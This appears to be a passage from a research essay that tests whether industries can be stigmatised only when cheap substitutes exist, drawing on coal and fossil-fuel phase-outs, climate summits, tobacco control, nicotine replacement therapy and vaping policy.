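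Heating shows that a substitute can exist for a long time without producing a stigma. Between 1985 and 2000 Sweden cut greenhouse gas emissions from its buildings by 85%, mainly by switching from oil to biomass, waste heat, heat pumps and other electric heating. Heating costs rose only slightly. Other countries could have used much of the same technology, but nobody launched a large campaign to stigmatise oil companies until the 2010s.

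Flying is the hardest case for the strong claim that an industry can be stigmatised only if it has cheap substitutes. Long flights have no good replacement, yet around 2018 Swedes began to speak of *flygskam*, or flight shame, and the idea spread to other countries, though it never came close to winning the support of a supermajority. Legal restrictions have been more cautious, and in 2023 France banned short domestic flights only where a train could make the journey in under two and a half hours.

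Limits on finance also weakened when fuel became harder to replace. At the Glasgow summit, 39 countries and financial institutions promised to stop funding fossil fuel projects abroad by the end of 2022. Russia then invaded Ukraine, and Europe needed other supplies of gas. Nazareth and colleagues report that the G7 countries soon allowed new public investment in fossil fuels to cover the shortfall. Their governments still believed in climate change, but giving up fossil fuels had become much more expensive.

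### Other reasons to single out coal

Coal smoke is visible and makes people ill. The Canadian province of Ontario closed all its coal plants between 2004 and 2014, mainly to clean the air. Coal had met a quarter of the province's electricity demand. Wind and solar power were still expensive for most of that decade, but Ontario replaced coal with nuclear power, gas, biomass, small renewable projects and hydropower from Quebec. The power sector's sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 99%.

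Nazareth and colleagues argue that large oil and gas companies have more influence over climate policy than coal companies do, partly through political donations, and that a few oil-producing states can block UN decisions, which require consensus. But coal also has powerful defenders. The British sustainability news site edie reported that India's objections at the Glasgow climate summit changed "phase out" to "phase down".

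Coal is also a convenient target for rich countries that no longer burn much of it. Britain and Canada led the campaign against coal power while producing a lot of oil and gas. After Glasgow, much of the press blamed India and China for weakening the text. Far fewer people asked why it contained no promise to produce less oil and gas, which would have cost Britain, Canada, Norway and the United States much more.

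Finally, a government can replace coal power without asking households to buy anything. Britain had 45 coal-fired generating units in 2019, but it has tens of millions of cars and gas boilers, whose owners have to pay to replace them. This is still a difference in exit cost, but it has little to do with the price of solar panels.

### Who promised to give up coal?

Britain and Canada launched the Powering Past Coal Alliance in 2017. Members promise to close their coal power stations and build no new ones, except for plants that capture their carbon dioxide. *Prospects for powering past coal* (Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2019) examines what kind of country joined.

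The alliance's members, then 30 countries and 22 states, provinces and cities, together had 4.4% of the world's coal power capacity. Half of the countries, including Fiji and Liechtenstein, had no working coal plants to give up.

The researchers estimated the promises' effect by comparing each country's closing date with the age at which its coal plants usually retire. The promises would close 46% of the members' coal capacity early, or about 2% of the world's. That would avoid 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, while the world's existing coal plants were on course to emit about 150 times as much. If gas replaced the coal, the promises would avoid only half as much carbon dioxide.

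To explain membership, the researchers compared the 69 countries that got at least 1% of their electricity from coal, 14 of which were members. They used logistic regression, a method that estimates how each characteristic of a country changes its odds of joining. They tried 11 characteristics, including wealth, air pollution, the age of coal plants and the share of electricity from renewables other than hydropower. The simplest model that fitted well needed only two. If *p* is the probability that a country is a member, it has the form

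log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × coal's share of electricity + *c* × quality of government,

where *b* and *c* are positive. Quality of government is a score from the organisation Freedom House for how transparent a government is and how free from corruption and undue influence. On this model, only five of the 18 biggest coal users had more than a 5% chance of joining: Spain, Germany, Japan, the United States and Australia.

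Most members were therefore states that could give up coal cheaply, and they were also better able to bear the cost. Their coal plants had a median age of 33 years, compared with 12 in China and 8 in Vietnam. Over ten years, electricity demand had grown by an average of 1.5% in member countries and by 116% in China. Jewell and colleagues conclude that an affordable "entrance fee" may matter more than the benefits of membership.

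They also found that low costs were not enough. A government with a small, ageing coal industry can let it close or subsidise it, and some post-Soviet states chose subsidies. Germany, by contrast, planned to give up coal by 2038 although coal supplied 46% of its electricity, with a recommended €40 billion in aid for the affected regions.

Countries with dirtier air were less likely to be members of the alliance, so pollution probably didn't drive membership directly. It may still have driven the condemnation of coal, since rich countries had often cleaned up their air before the alliance existed. The share of wind, solar and other non-hydro renewables had little effect on membership. This counts mildly against the substitute theory, although that share is a poor measure of what replacing coal would cost. With only 14 members and 11 characteristics that tend to rise and fall together, the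 study cannot separate the causes cleanly. It also measures what governments promised rather than how people felt about coal companies, so it bears mainly on the narrow version of the claim, which concerns laws.

### Britain's coal exit

Coal supplied about two-fifths of Britain's electricity in 2012. A carbon tax on power generators, introduced in 2013, helped gas displace coal, and wind farms took a growing share. In 2015 the government announced that it would end coal power by 2025. The last coal plant closed in September 2024.

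The figures that Jewell and colleagues collected show that the promise cost much less than the one made by the Netherlands, whose coal plants were nearly new.

| | Britain | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of coal plants in 2019 | 47 years | 10 years |
| Promised end of coal power | 2025 | 2030 |
| Average age at that date | 53 years | 21 years |
| Usual lifetime of a coal plant | 44 years | 36 years |
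| Average working life given up | None | 15 years |

British plants that ran until 2025 would on average have lasted nine years longer than usual. Even the youngest would have been 34, the earliest age at which any British coal plant had retired since 2000. Britain was already far along in phasing out coal when it began recruiting other countries to the campaign against it in 2017. The substitute came before the campaign in Britain, but at first it was largely another fossil fuel, which activists also want to stigmatise. The Dutch promise to give up coal is harder to explain by the availability of substitutes, since the Netherlands had far more to lose.

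### From coal to all fossil fuels

The Glasgow text was the first decision of the annual UN climate summit (the Conference of the Parties, or COP) to target fossil fuels explicitly, according to *COP26*, a report by the British climate news site Carbon Brief. It applied only to "unabated" coal power, meaning plants that do not capture their carbon dioxide, and to "inefficient" subsidies for fossil fuels. The next two summits repeated the wording on coal.

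In Dubai in 2023, at least 127 countries backed a phase-out of all fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *COP28* (2023) reports that early drafts of the text offered several forms of "phase-out". The head of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, then urged its members to reject any text that targeted fossil fuels instead of emissions, and China and India objected to targets for particular sectors. Five days later, the draft no longer included the phrase. The final text called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems".

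This was the first summit decision to name all fossil fuels, and it did not exempt those that are hard to replace, such as aviation fuel. But some scientists thought the words "in energy systems" left out fossil fuels used in industry or as raw materials for chemicals, where substitutes are often poor.

The wording went no further at the 2025 summit in Brazil, where more than 80 countries wanted a "roadmap" away from fossil fuels. The adopted text mentioned only the "UAE Consensus", the name of the Dubai decision, as UN DESA's *Belém COP30 delivers climate finance boost* reports. Brazil wrote a roadmap anyway, but the diplomat who presented it in November 2026 told delegates that it was "not a mandate" (Dunne, 2026, *Fossil-fuel roadmap presented at COP31*).

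Colombia and the Netherlands tried another approach in April 2026, inviting willing countries to Santa Marta, on the Colombian coast, for the first conference devoted to moving away from fossil fuels. Dunne (2026), in *Santa Marta*, reports that 57 countries came, representing a third of the world economy. The hosts did not invite China, Russia or the United States. The participants agreed to work voluntarily on national roadmaps, but the outcome did not include the binding fossil fuel treaty that 18 countries support.

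Colombia and the Netherlands' *Co-Host Takeaways on the First Conference on Transitioning Away from Fossil Fuels* (2026) gives the substitute theory unusually direct support. It lists "weak public legitimacy for closure when alternatives remain uncertain" among the barriers to closing oil fields and mines. This point comes from discussion among officials and campaigners, without data, but most of them wanted fossil fuels to decline and had no reason to exaggerate the obstacle.

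Within months Colombia had left the coalition. The country's new president, who took office in August, had promised to revive oil and gas exploration. His environment minister argued that restrictions on gas had caused shortages and pushed some industries towards dirtier fuels, according to PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026). He was defending gas as a substitute for something worse. That argument is hard to make for coal, which may be one more reason why coal is easier to condemn.

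The COP31 climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 was the first since 2009 to end without an overall political agreement. A group of OPEC members led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels. More than 130 parties refused to adopt a text without one, according to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026) dispute this account in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They write that many developing countries would have accepted such a text, and they blame the European Union for insisting that it mention fossil fuels.

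Even on the less flattering account, a large group of governments preferred no agreement to one that did not mention fossil fuels. No summit agreement before 2021 had mentioned them. The proposed text relied heavily on capturing carbon dioxide, which some observers took as an attempt to justify burning fossil fuels for longer. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that needing to justify an action is a sign that a norm exists. But a body that works by consensus cannot adopt a norm that oil exporters reject, however many other countries hold it.

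Governments found it easier to agree on the substitute. Around 80 countries in Antalya signed a pledge that electricity should supply 35% of the energy the world's consumers use by 2035, Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports. The pledge did not require the electricity to be clean, so a country can promote electric cars and heat pumps without condemning anyone, including the companies that burn gas to power them.

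### Cheap but less popular

Recent American opinion suggests that a cheap substitute is not enough to create a stigma. In *Support for renewables shrinks as fossil fuel interest grows*, Radtke reports the results of a Pew Research Center survey of 5,085 adults conducted in April and May 2025.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults: favour expanding wind and solar | 79% | 60% |
| All adults: favour expanding oil, coal and gas | 20% | 39% |
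| Republicans: support for oil and gas | 35% | 67% |
| Republicans: favourable view of nuclear power | 53% | 69% |
| Democrats: favourable view of nuclear power | 37% | 52% |

Democrats also moved towards fossil fuels, though Republicans account for much of the change. Wind and solar power were already cheap in 2020. New solar power became more expensive afterwards, but in 2025 it still cost about a quarter less than new gas power. Price cannot explain the rise of nuclear power either. The latest American nuclear expansion, in Georgia, took 15 years and cost $35 billion.

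Pew did not ask people why they had changed their minds. Kenneth Gillingham, an economist at Yale, attributes the shift to a successful effort to tie renewable energy to the culture war. Republicans who once supported it now risk seeming disloyal to Donald Trump. Earlier Pew surveys also found Republicans worried that climate policy would hurt the economy. But attitudes vary by technology. About 69% of all adults favoured offshore wind, which Trump has tried to stop, and support for electric cars rose by four points in a year.

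A defender of the substitute theory can answer that a legitimate substitute must be socially acceptable as well as affordable, and that many Republicans no longer find wind and solar power acceptable. This is a fair reply, but it changes what the theory predicts. Acceptance can disappear for political reasons largely regardless of price, so campaigners cannot just wait for a technology to become cheap. Proposing a market solution based on green technology made Republicans in the Duke experiment more willing to believe a climate forecast, but it might not do so today if they associate that technology with their opponents.

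Fossil fuels are unlikely to carry a strong stigma in a country where two in five adults want to produce more of them. This is an inference, because the survey measures which energy sources people want more of, not their opinion of oil companies, and a person can dislike an industry while wanting cheaper petrol.

### Should campaigners say that renewables have won?

Jaccard thinks enthusiasm about cheap renewables can delay climate policy. He describes an environmentalist advising a cabinet minister to tell colleagues that renewables were already cheaper than fossil fuels. Jaccard asked why, in that case, the government needed to do anything, and the minister said he had been thinking the same.

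Jaccard's economic argument is that fossil fuels become cheaper as people stop buying them. Suppose coal power costs $60 per megawatt-hour and renewable power costs $55. Buyers switch to renewables, demand for coal falls, and its price drops until coal power costs $50. Coal power is now cheaper than renewable power, and a carbon tax would have to add more than $5 per megawatt-hour to reverse that. Jaccard expects that oil could fall below $20 a barrel if the world seriously cut its emissions, so he considers carbon prices or regulations essential.

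He also argues that governments don't have to wait for a cheaper technology. His five examples of rapid change through compulsory policies and existing technology are Ontario's coal exit, Sweden's heating, Norway's cars, France's nuclear power stations and Brazil's ethanol. All five policies made energy services more expensive, and Ontario's electricity prices rose by about 15%. A substitute can therefore be more expensive than the original, as long as people will tolerate the price. These are selected successes, though, and climate was not the main motive in three of them.

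McKibben takes nearly the opposite view of how cheap renewables affect politics. He argues that the fossil fuel industry could block change for decades because its product was cheaper than clean energy, and that now that clean energy is cheaper, campaigners can ask people to switch to something better. He still supports carbon pricing and divestment from banks that lend to oil companies.

Jaccard and McKibben therefore disagree less about policy than about what to tell politicians. Jaccard's evidence that the message backfires is mostly anecdotal, and his other main objection, that price comparisons ignore the cost of storage, is weaker now that batteries are cheaper. But the fossil fuel industry has much more reason to fight solar panels now than when they were expensive, which gives some reason to doubt McKibben's optimism. He himself writes that cheap clean energy has frightened and angered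 the owners of oil wells and coal mines in the United States, and that the Trump administration tried to halt offshore wind farms already under construction and froze $7 billion for household solar power.

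## Did tobacco lose its standing because smokers had help to quit?

Smoking was already losing its respectability in the United States when nicotine gum, the first effective medicine for quitting, went on sale there in 1984. In 1964 the surgeon general, the federal government's leading spokesman on public health, had reported that cigarettes cause lung cancer. By 1983 the share of adults who smoked had fallen by about a quarter, and states had passed dozens of laws restricting where people could smoke. The gum therefore cannot explain how the stigma began, though it may have contributed later, when blame spread from smokers to the tobacco companies.

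### Smoking rates before and after the medicines

A cessation aid is a medicine or service that helps people stop smoking. The best known is nicotine replacement therapy (NRT), which supplies nicotine without smoke, usually through gum or a skin patch. In the table, the smoking rates up to 2006 come from CDC's *Percentage of adults who were current, former, or never smokers*, a set of federal survey results. The rates for 2015 and 2022 come from the American Lung Association's *Adult Smoking Rate Trends By Sex, Race, and Age*. The preliminary figure for 2025 comes from Stobbe (2026), *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook*. The dates of the medicines come from *History of Smoking Cessation*, an exhibition at the Medical University of South Carolina.

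| Year | Adults who smoked | Share of the 1965–2025 fall completed | NRT on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 42.4% | 0% | None |
| 1974 | 37.1% | 16% | None |
| 1983 | 32.1% | 31% | None |
| 1990 | 25.5% | 51% | Gum, on prescription since 1984 |
| 1995 | 24.7% | 53% | Patches too, since 1992 |
| 1997 | 24.7% | 53% | Both without a prescription, since 1996 |
| 2006 | 20.8% | 65% | As above, plus lozenges |
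| 2015 | 15.1% | 82% | As above |
| 2022 | 11.6% | 92% | As above |
| 2025 | 9% | 100% | As above |

Almost a third of the fall in smoking came before nicotine gum went on sale, and about half came before patches did. The smoking rate dropped by 0.57 percentage points a year up to 1983 and by 0.62 a year from 1983 to 1995. Over the next eleven years, when smokers could buy gum and patches at a pharmacy without seeing a doctor, it dropped by only 0.35 a year. The pace then recovered to 0.62, as vapes were also spreading. Stobbe credits the long decline to taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, public education and changing social attitudes, and does not mention medicines.

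In the CDC figures, the share of adults who smoked fell by 10.3 percentage points between 1965 and 1983, while the share of ex-smokers rose by 8.2. Between 1983 and 2006, the share of smokers fell by another 11.3 points, but the share of ex-smokers also fell, by 0.8, while the share of people who had never smoked rose by 12.1. Many people still quit in the later period, since new ex-smokers had to replace those who died. But the main change was that fewer young people started smoking, and nicotine patches don't help people who have never smoked.

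### The rights of non-smokers

Around 1900, a moral crusade much like the one against alcohol had already persuaded a dozen American states to ban cigarettes. Most of these states were in the Midwest, where people smoked relatively little. Enforcing the bans was controversial, and by 1927 the states had repealed them all, according to *Policies Restricting Smoking in Public Places and the Workplace* (1986), a chapter in a later surgeon general's report. By mid-century, more than half of American men smoked.

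The campaigners of the 1970s asked for much less. Jesse Steinfeld, the surgeon general at the start of the decade, wanted a "Bill of Rights for the Nonsmoker as well as the smoker", as the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Cartoonists Take Up Smoking* recounts. From 1972 airlines had to offer no-smoking sections. Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973, Connecticut made restaurants provide no-smoking sections in 1974, and Minnesota banned smoking in most public places, except in designated areas, in 1975. The share of Americans living in a state with any such restriction rose from 8% in 1971 to 80% by 1986.

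Attitudes changed over the same period. In federal surveys, the share of adults who wanted smoking confined to fewer places rose from 52% in 1964 to 70% in 1975, and among smokers it rose from 34% to 51%. By 1981, two-thirds of high school seniors said they preferred to date non-smokers. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, concluded that health campaigns between 1972 and 1977 had "greatly changed public attitudes", according to a document quoted in SourceWatch's *Public favors smoking restrictions*.

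Smokers had no effective medicine to help them quit during these years, but most people who supported the restrictions did not need one. The share of adults who did not smoke rose from 58% in 1965 to 68% in 1983. The laws also let smokers smoke elsewhere, so a smoker in Minnesota might have to wait until after dinner but did not have to quit. In 1981, only 20% of Americans told Gallup that they would ban the sale of cigarettes. The narrow version of the substitute claim predicts this disapproval without a ban, although people may oppose a ban for other reasons, such as a dislike of prohibition.

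States that grew tobacco were the slowest to restrict smoking. Three of the six biggest producers, North Carolina, Virginia and Tennessee, still had no law on smoking in public places in 1986. Like the oil exporters at climate summits, they had an income to protect that no cessation aid could replace.

Smoking lost its standing well before nicotine replacement therapy (NRT) arrived, but the tobacco industry lost much of its own standing afterwards. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights (2021), a campaign group, recalls that the industry spent $6 million to defeat a proposed Californian smoking law at the polls in 1978, and beat a second proposal in 1980. By the 1990s, California's own health department was running advertisements that attacked the industry.

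### What gum and patches achieved

The development of nicotine gum began when researchers at Lund University in Sweden noticed that submarine crews who could not smoke on board used snus, an oral tobacco, instead. They suggested to the drug company AB Leo that pure nicotine might help people quit. Its research director, Ove Fernö, a heavy smoker, took up the idea.

In 1982 British researchers published the first randomised, double-blind trial of nicotine gum's effect on quitting, in which the gum more than doubled the success rate of a placebo. Later trials of NRT had broadly similar results. Amodei and Lamb (2008), in *Over-The-Counter Nicotine Replacement Therapy*, report that about 7% of people who used NRT without a prescription or much other support stayed off cigarettes for more than six months, compared with about 3.5% of people who tried to quit unaided.

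This makes the national figures puzzling. Americans used nicotine replacement therapy in 2–3 million attempts to quit a year from 1993 to 1995, and in 6–7 million a year from 1996 to 1998, after it became available without a prescription. Yet the smoking rate was 24.7% in both 1995 and 1997. Researchers in Massachusetts and California also found no improvement in long-term success that they could attribute to the change.

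Most of the puzzle is arithmetic. Amodei and Lamb multiply three quantities: the share of smokers who try to quit in a year (*Q*), the share of those attempts that involve NRT (*N*), and the share of such attempts that succeed (*E*). Adding the people who quit without NRT gives

annual quit rate = *Q* × *N* × 7% + *Q* × (1 − *N*) × 3.5%.

The figures in the table assume that 40% of smokers try to quit each year. The last row starts from a smoking rate of 20% and assumes that new smokers exactly replace smokers who die.

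| | NRT in 10% of attempts | NRT in 20% of attempts | NRT in every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit with NRT | 0.28% | 0.56% | 2.80% |
| Quit without NRT | 1.26% | 1.12% | 0% |
| All who quit in a year | 1.54% | 1.68% | 2.80% |
| Smoking rate after ten years | 17.1% | 16.9% | 15.1% |

Doubling the use of NRT therefore raises the annual quit rate by only 0.14 percentage points. The effect is small because a minority of smokers try to quit, a minority of those use NRT, and NRT doubles a chance of success that is low to begin with. The CDC survey has a margin of error of up to 1.2 points, so it could not have detected such a change. Even if every smoker who tried to quit used NRT, the smoking rate would fall only about two points further in ten years. To get the rate below 10% in a decade, Amodei and Lamb had to assume that many more people try to quit, more of them use NRT, and all attempts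 succeed far more often.

Trials may overstate how well the medicine works. Chapman and MacKenzie (2010), in *The Global Research Neglect of Unassisted Smoking Cessation*, point out that volunteers in trials get free drugs and a lot of attention. Most of the trials that checked also found that volunteers could tell whether they had received nicotine or a placebo, which they are not supposed to know. Surveys of ordinary smokers probably understate the medicine's effect, because people who have failed before are more likely to seek help, and people tend to forget brief failed attempts to quit unaided. In a study that followed smokers in five countries over time, which reduces the problem of memory, those who used NRT had 2.2 times the odds of staying off cigarettes for six months. NRT probably helps the individuals who use it without making much difference to a country as a whole.

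Researchers who examined monthly smoking rates in Australia from 1995 to 2006 found effects from cigarette prices and anti-smoking advertisements, but not from sales of nicotine replacement therapy (NRT). Chapman writes in *The inverse impact law of smoking cessation* that daily smoking in Australia fell from 23.8% to 16.6% between 1995 and 2007, although the country offered hardly any services to help smokers quit.

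### How most people quit

Chapman and MacKenzie's 2010 review of the research found that between two-thirds and three-quarters of ex-smokers had quit without medicine or counselling. In 1986, two years after nicotine gum reached American pharmacies, the American Cancer Society estimated that over 90% of the 37 million Americans who had quit since the surgeon general's 1964 report had done so without such help.

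Most people who quit smoking can do so without nicotine replacement therapy (NRT) even if NRT doubles a person's chances. In Amodei and Lamb's example, 20% of attempts use NRT, and two-thirds of the people who quit still do so without it because so many more people try that way. Smith and Chapman (2014) complain in *Quitting unassisted* that researchers usually report success rates rather than numbers of ex-smokers, which hides how much unaided quitting has contributed.

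"Unaided" is slightly misleading, though. Chapman and MacKenzie apply it to anyone who quit without medicine or counselling, including people who stopped because cigarettes became more expensive or their office banned smoking. Many of these people were under pressure to quit, and social disapproval was probably part of it.

Chapman and MacKenzie also worry that promoting NRT can backfire. American smokers saw about three times as many advertisements for cessation drugs as official messages about quitting, and the drug companies encouraged them to think willpower was hopeless. A smoker who tries the recommended medicine and fails may see no point in trying without it. If so, advertising a substitute can make the original product seem harder to give up. In poor countries the substitute may also be unaffordable. By one estimate from 2000, three months of NRT in Indonesia cost as much as seven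 years' supply of cigarettes.

### From habit to addiction

Medicinal nicotine may have mattered more to scientists than to smokers. In 1964 the surgeon general's advisers called smoking a habit, not an addiction. Under the World Health Organization definitions they used, an addictive drug generally caused physical dependence, and they thought nicotine did not. In 1988 a surgeon general's report called nicotine addictive. In *The power of a drug*, a thesis at the University of California, San Francisco, Brar (2015) argues that this change could not have happened without medicinal nicotine.

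People who stopped smoking often became irritable, anxious and unable to concentrate, but their symptoms varied so much that some researchers doubted whether a withdrawal syndrome existed. If there was one, smokers might have been missing the ritual of smoking rather than the drug. The gum gave people nicotine without the ritual, and their symptoms eased, which suggested that a lack of nicotine had caused them. Fernö's team also developed a blood test for nicotine while working on the gum. Other researchers used it to show that smokers of weak cigarettes could have as much nicotine in their blood as smokers of much stronger ones, apparently because they adjusted how they smoked to get the dose they wanted.

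Brar shows convincingly that the gum was useful to this research, but less convincingly that it was necessary. Researchers might have given people nicotine in some other form, and the work on weak cigarettes needed the blood test, not the gum. The American Psychiatric Association recognised tobacco dependence as a disorder in 1980, four years before American smokers could buy the gum. The gum mattered because scientists had it, so this is not a case of an affordable substitute changing consumers' minds. Brar also reports a rival view from historians, that experts could call tobacco addictive only once smokers had become social outcasts, which would mean that the stigma helped to produce the label.

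Calling smoking an addiction threatened the tobacco companies' best defence, that adults freely choose to smoke. According to MUSC, the Tobacco Institute and tobacco executives lobbied the psychiatrists not to classify it as one, although their recorded concern was that health insurance would start paying for treatment. Philip Morris repeatedly threatened to stop buying chemicals from Dow, whose subsidiary sold nicotine gum in America, unless Dow toned down the gum's marketing. The industry campaigned against the conclusions of the 1988 report, and as late as 1997 the president of Philip Morris testified that cigarettes were no more addictive than gummy bears.

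The addiction label probably helped to move blame from smokers to companies. California's health department said of its campaign that "smokers were cast as the victims of the industry rather than villains", and smokers are easier to see as victims if they cannot easily stop. But lawsuits and leaked company documents also badly damaged the industry in the 1990s by showing what its executives had known. Brar does not try to measure how much the label contributed, and the gum's contribution is even harder to estimate.

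### Going without

Tobacco is a counterexample to the claim that an industry can be stigmatised only if its product has a substitute, because smoking became disreputable before smokers had a substitute and most of those who quit never used one. It is weaker evidence about industries whose products people cannot do without.

A cigarette partly meets a need that earlier cigarettes created. Much of the relief it gives an addicted smoker is from withdrawal, which fades after quitting. Quitting is therefore hard at first but gets easier, and ex-smokers eventually have better health and more money. In a British survey from the early 1980s, 53% of ex-smokers remembered quitting as "not at all difficult", though a survey of ex-smokers leaves out everyone who failed. By contrast, a household that turns off its gas boiler without replacing it will be as cold next winter as it is this winter. People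 needed warmth and light long before they burned fossil fuels, and an economy's need for energy does not fade when it stops burning them.

Tobacco was also easier to condemn than fossil fuels are. Non-smokers were already a majority in 1965, and every smoker who quit added to that majority. They could disapprove of smoking without hypocrisy or any change to their own lives, but almost everyone in a rich country uses fossil fuels.

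A supporter of the substitute theory could therefore restate it to say that a stigma can take hold when people can give up a product fairly easily, either because they have a replacement or because they can live well without one. Tobacco fits this version. The change makes the theory more plausible but also harder to test, because ease of giving up a product can't be looked up like a price, and researchers may be tempted to infer it from a campaign's success.

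### Blaming smokers and blaming companies

Campaigners against tobacco have stigmatised both smokers and the companies that supply them. The title of Voigt's *If you smoke, you stink* (2013) comes from an advertisement by Britain's National Health Service, in which a man in a bar approaches a young woman, smells smoke on her, looks disgusted and leaves. The advertisement is meant to make smoking embarrassing and gives no information about health.

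Such campaigns can hurt people. In one study that Voigt cites, 38% of smokers agreed that most people think less of someone who smokes. Smokers may hide their habit from doctors who could help them, and some American employers refuse to hire smokers. A few also reject people who use NRT, so someone who has switched to the medicine can still be stigmatised. The burden also falls mainly on disadvantaged people. Americans with the lowest incomes and the least education smoke at least three times as much as the general population, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *U.S. smoking rate hits an all-time low*.

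The moral objection is that blame is fair only if people could reasonably have acted otherwise. Many smokers became addicted young, want to stop and have repeatedly failed. If they cannot get effective help, disapproval punishes them for something they cannot easily change, and the shame may make quitting harder. On this view, a society should offer smokers help before it condemns them, so cessation aids matter morally even if they have little effect on the smoking rate.

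The public health scholar Ronald Bayer replies that stigma may be worth the harm it does to smokers. It may be unfair to poor smokers in the short run, he argues, but they gain the most if it leads them to quit or stops their children from starting. There is some evidence that stigma reduces smoking. One American study estimated that if every state disapproved of smoking as much as California did, tobacco consumption would fall by 15%, about the same effect as raising the price of a pack by $1.17. The record of unaided quitting also suggests that smokers can quit without medicine.

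But that record describes the people who succeeded. If only about 3.5% of unaided attempts last, most people who try this year will fail, however many have quit over the decades. Voigt also doubts that anyone can weigh shame and lost jobs against better health on a single scale. Bayer's argument is strongest for mild disapproval, such as making people smoke outside, and weakest for refusing to hire smokers.

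Voigt prefers campaigns against the industry, such as the American "Truth" campaign, which placed body bags around a tobacco company's headquarters and sent someone with a lie detector to confront a marketing director. The objection about addiction does not apply to executives and shareholders, who do not need treatment to stop selling cigarettes. Studies have linked anti-industry campaigns to stronger intentions to quit and to whether young people start smoking. But the research Voigt reviews did not find that they led more smokers to stop, which may be a drawback of shifting the blame to the industry.

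## Do vapes and other nicotine products make a cigarette ban easier to win?

Vapes are a much closer substitute for cigarettes than gum or patches, because they let smokers keep the ritual of smoking as well as the nicotine. Vapes, snus, nicotine pouches and heated tobacco are nicotine alternatives, meaning consumer products that deliver nicotine without burning tobacco. Shapiro (2026), in *Global State of Tobacco Harm Reduction*, puts the number of users at 200 million, a fifth to a quarter of the number of smokers.

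There is only weak evidence that vapes and other nicotine products have made cigarette bans more popular. We would expect them to if people need a good substitute before they will support banning a stigmatised product. Britain has passed a gradual ban on cigarettes while letting adults buy vapes, but New Zealand repealed a similar law even though vaping was common there too. Smokers seem to prefer a ban that comes with help to quit over one that comes with a different source of nicotine.

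### What smokers want in return for a ban

In *Support for banning sale of smoked tobacco products among adults who smoke*, Le Grande, Borland and colleagues (2024) analysed whether 14,363 smokers in Australia, Canada, England and the United States would support a total ban on smoked tobacco if the government did something for smokers at the same time.

| Year | What the government would do | Smokers who supported the ban |
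|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Provide help to quit | 36.6% |
| 2020 | Encourage smokers to switch to products such as vapes and NRT | 26.9% |
| 2022 | The same as in 2020 | 26.3% |

Smokers were less supportive of the ban when it came with a substitute, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But the wording and the year changed together, so the survey can't separate their effects. For example, an outbreak of lung injuries among American vapers in 2019 may have made vapes less attractive. Support barely changed between 2020 and 2022, when the wording stayed the same, so a steady decline probably doesn't explain the result, though a sudden drop after 2018 still could.

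In England, support was about the same for both versions. English health officials were more favourable to vaping than those in many other countries, so English smokers may have taken the offer of a substitute more seriously.

The survey also had no question about a ban with nothing offered in return, so it cannot show whether vapes make a ban more popular. Surveys from several countries published by 2015, when fewer people vaped, found that 25–38% of smokers would support a ban within about ten years, a similar range.

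An older American survey suggests that smokers do care about what they can still buy. *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products* (Fix, O'Connor and colleagues, 2011) reports on 678 people who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day. If nicotine were easily available in other forms, 30% would support a ban on cigarettes, but only 19% would support a ban on all tobacco. A majority, 67%, would accept cigarettes with less nicotine.

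Le Grande and colleagues found that smokers were most likely to support a ban if they badly wanted to quit, planned to quit within six months or had recently used nicotine replacement therapy. A ban may appeal to them because it would remove the temptation to smoke. They have less reason to want another product that keeps them addicted.

### A puzzle from Hong Kong

*Positive perceptions of electronic cigarettes relative to combustible cigarettes* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a 2015 telephone survey of 2,004 adults in Hong Kong, most of whom had never smoked. About 64% supported a ban on cigarette sales, and about 71% supported a ban in ten years' time if a nicotine product not made from tobacco was available. The availability of a substitute may explain the higher support, but so could the ten-year delay.

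The researchers also compared people by how harmful and addictive they thought e-cigarettes were relative to ordinary cigarettes. After adjustment for age, education, smoking and other characteristics, people with a positive view had 0.63 times the odds of supporting a sales ban that people with a negative view had. For example, if 70% of people with a negative view supported the ban (odds of 2.33), about 60% of people with a positive view would support it (odds of 1.47).

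Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence for renormalisation, in which a stigmatised practice becomes socially acceptable again. On this view, e-cigarettes look so much like cigarettes that people who approve of one become more tolerant of the other. The full results make this interpretation less convincing.

| View of e-cigarettes | Share of adults | Odds of supporting a ban on cigarette sales, compared with people who had a negative view |
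|---|---|---|
| Negative | 9.5% | 1.00 |
| Neutral | 14.0% | 0.72 |
| Positive | 24.0% | 0.63 |
| Mixed | 36.6% | 0.72 |
| Did not know | 15.9% | 0.62 |

The small group with a negative view of e-cigarettes was unusually keen on banning cigarette sales, while support was fairly similar among everyone else. People who did not know how harmful or addictive e-cigarettes were had almost the same odds of supporting the ban as people who liked them, and it is hard to see how e-cigarettes could renormalise smoking for people with no opinion of them. People who liked e-cigarettes were also no less willing to ban smoking itself.

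A cross-sectional survey questions each person only once, so it cannot show whether thinking well of e-cigarettes causes people to oppose bans. People who dislike bans may look for reasons to think well of e-cigarettes, or a general distrust of health officials may lead people both to like e-cigarettes and to oppose bans. Fewer than one in five of the people interviewers tried to reach took part.

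Still, the result doesn't fit the substitute theory well. People who thought e-cigarettes were the better product were also less likely than people with a negative view to support the conditional ban, though the theory implies they should have been the most willing to give up cigarettes for a substitute.

### A kinder ban, or more respectable smoking?

The philosophers Grill and Voigt (2015), in *The case for banning cigarettes*, argue that nicotine alternatives would make a ban more humane. They think an effective ban would be justified even without e-cigarettes, because smoking shortens a lifelong smoker's life by about ten years and harms disadvantaged people most. But a ban would restrict freedom and leave many addicted people in withdrawal, and e-cigarettes would reduce both problems.

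Grill and Voigt add that if a cigarette ban works, there is little need to worry that e-cigarettes will make smoking respectable again or that young vapers will move on to cigarettes. This is a good answer for a government that has already decided on a ban, but it does not help campaigners still trying to win one, because smoking could regain respectability and weaken their support before the law is passed.

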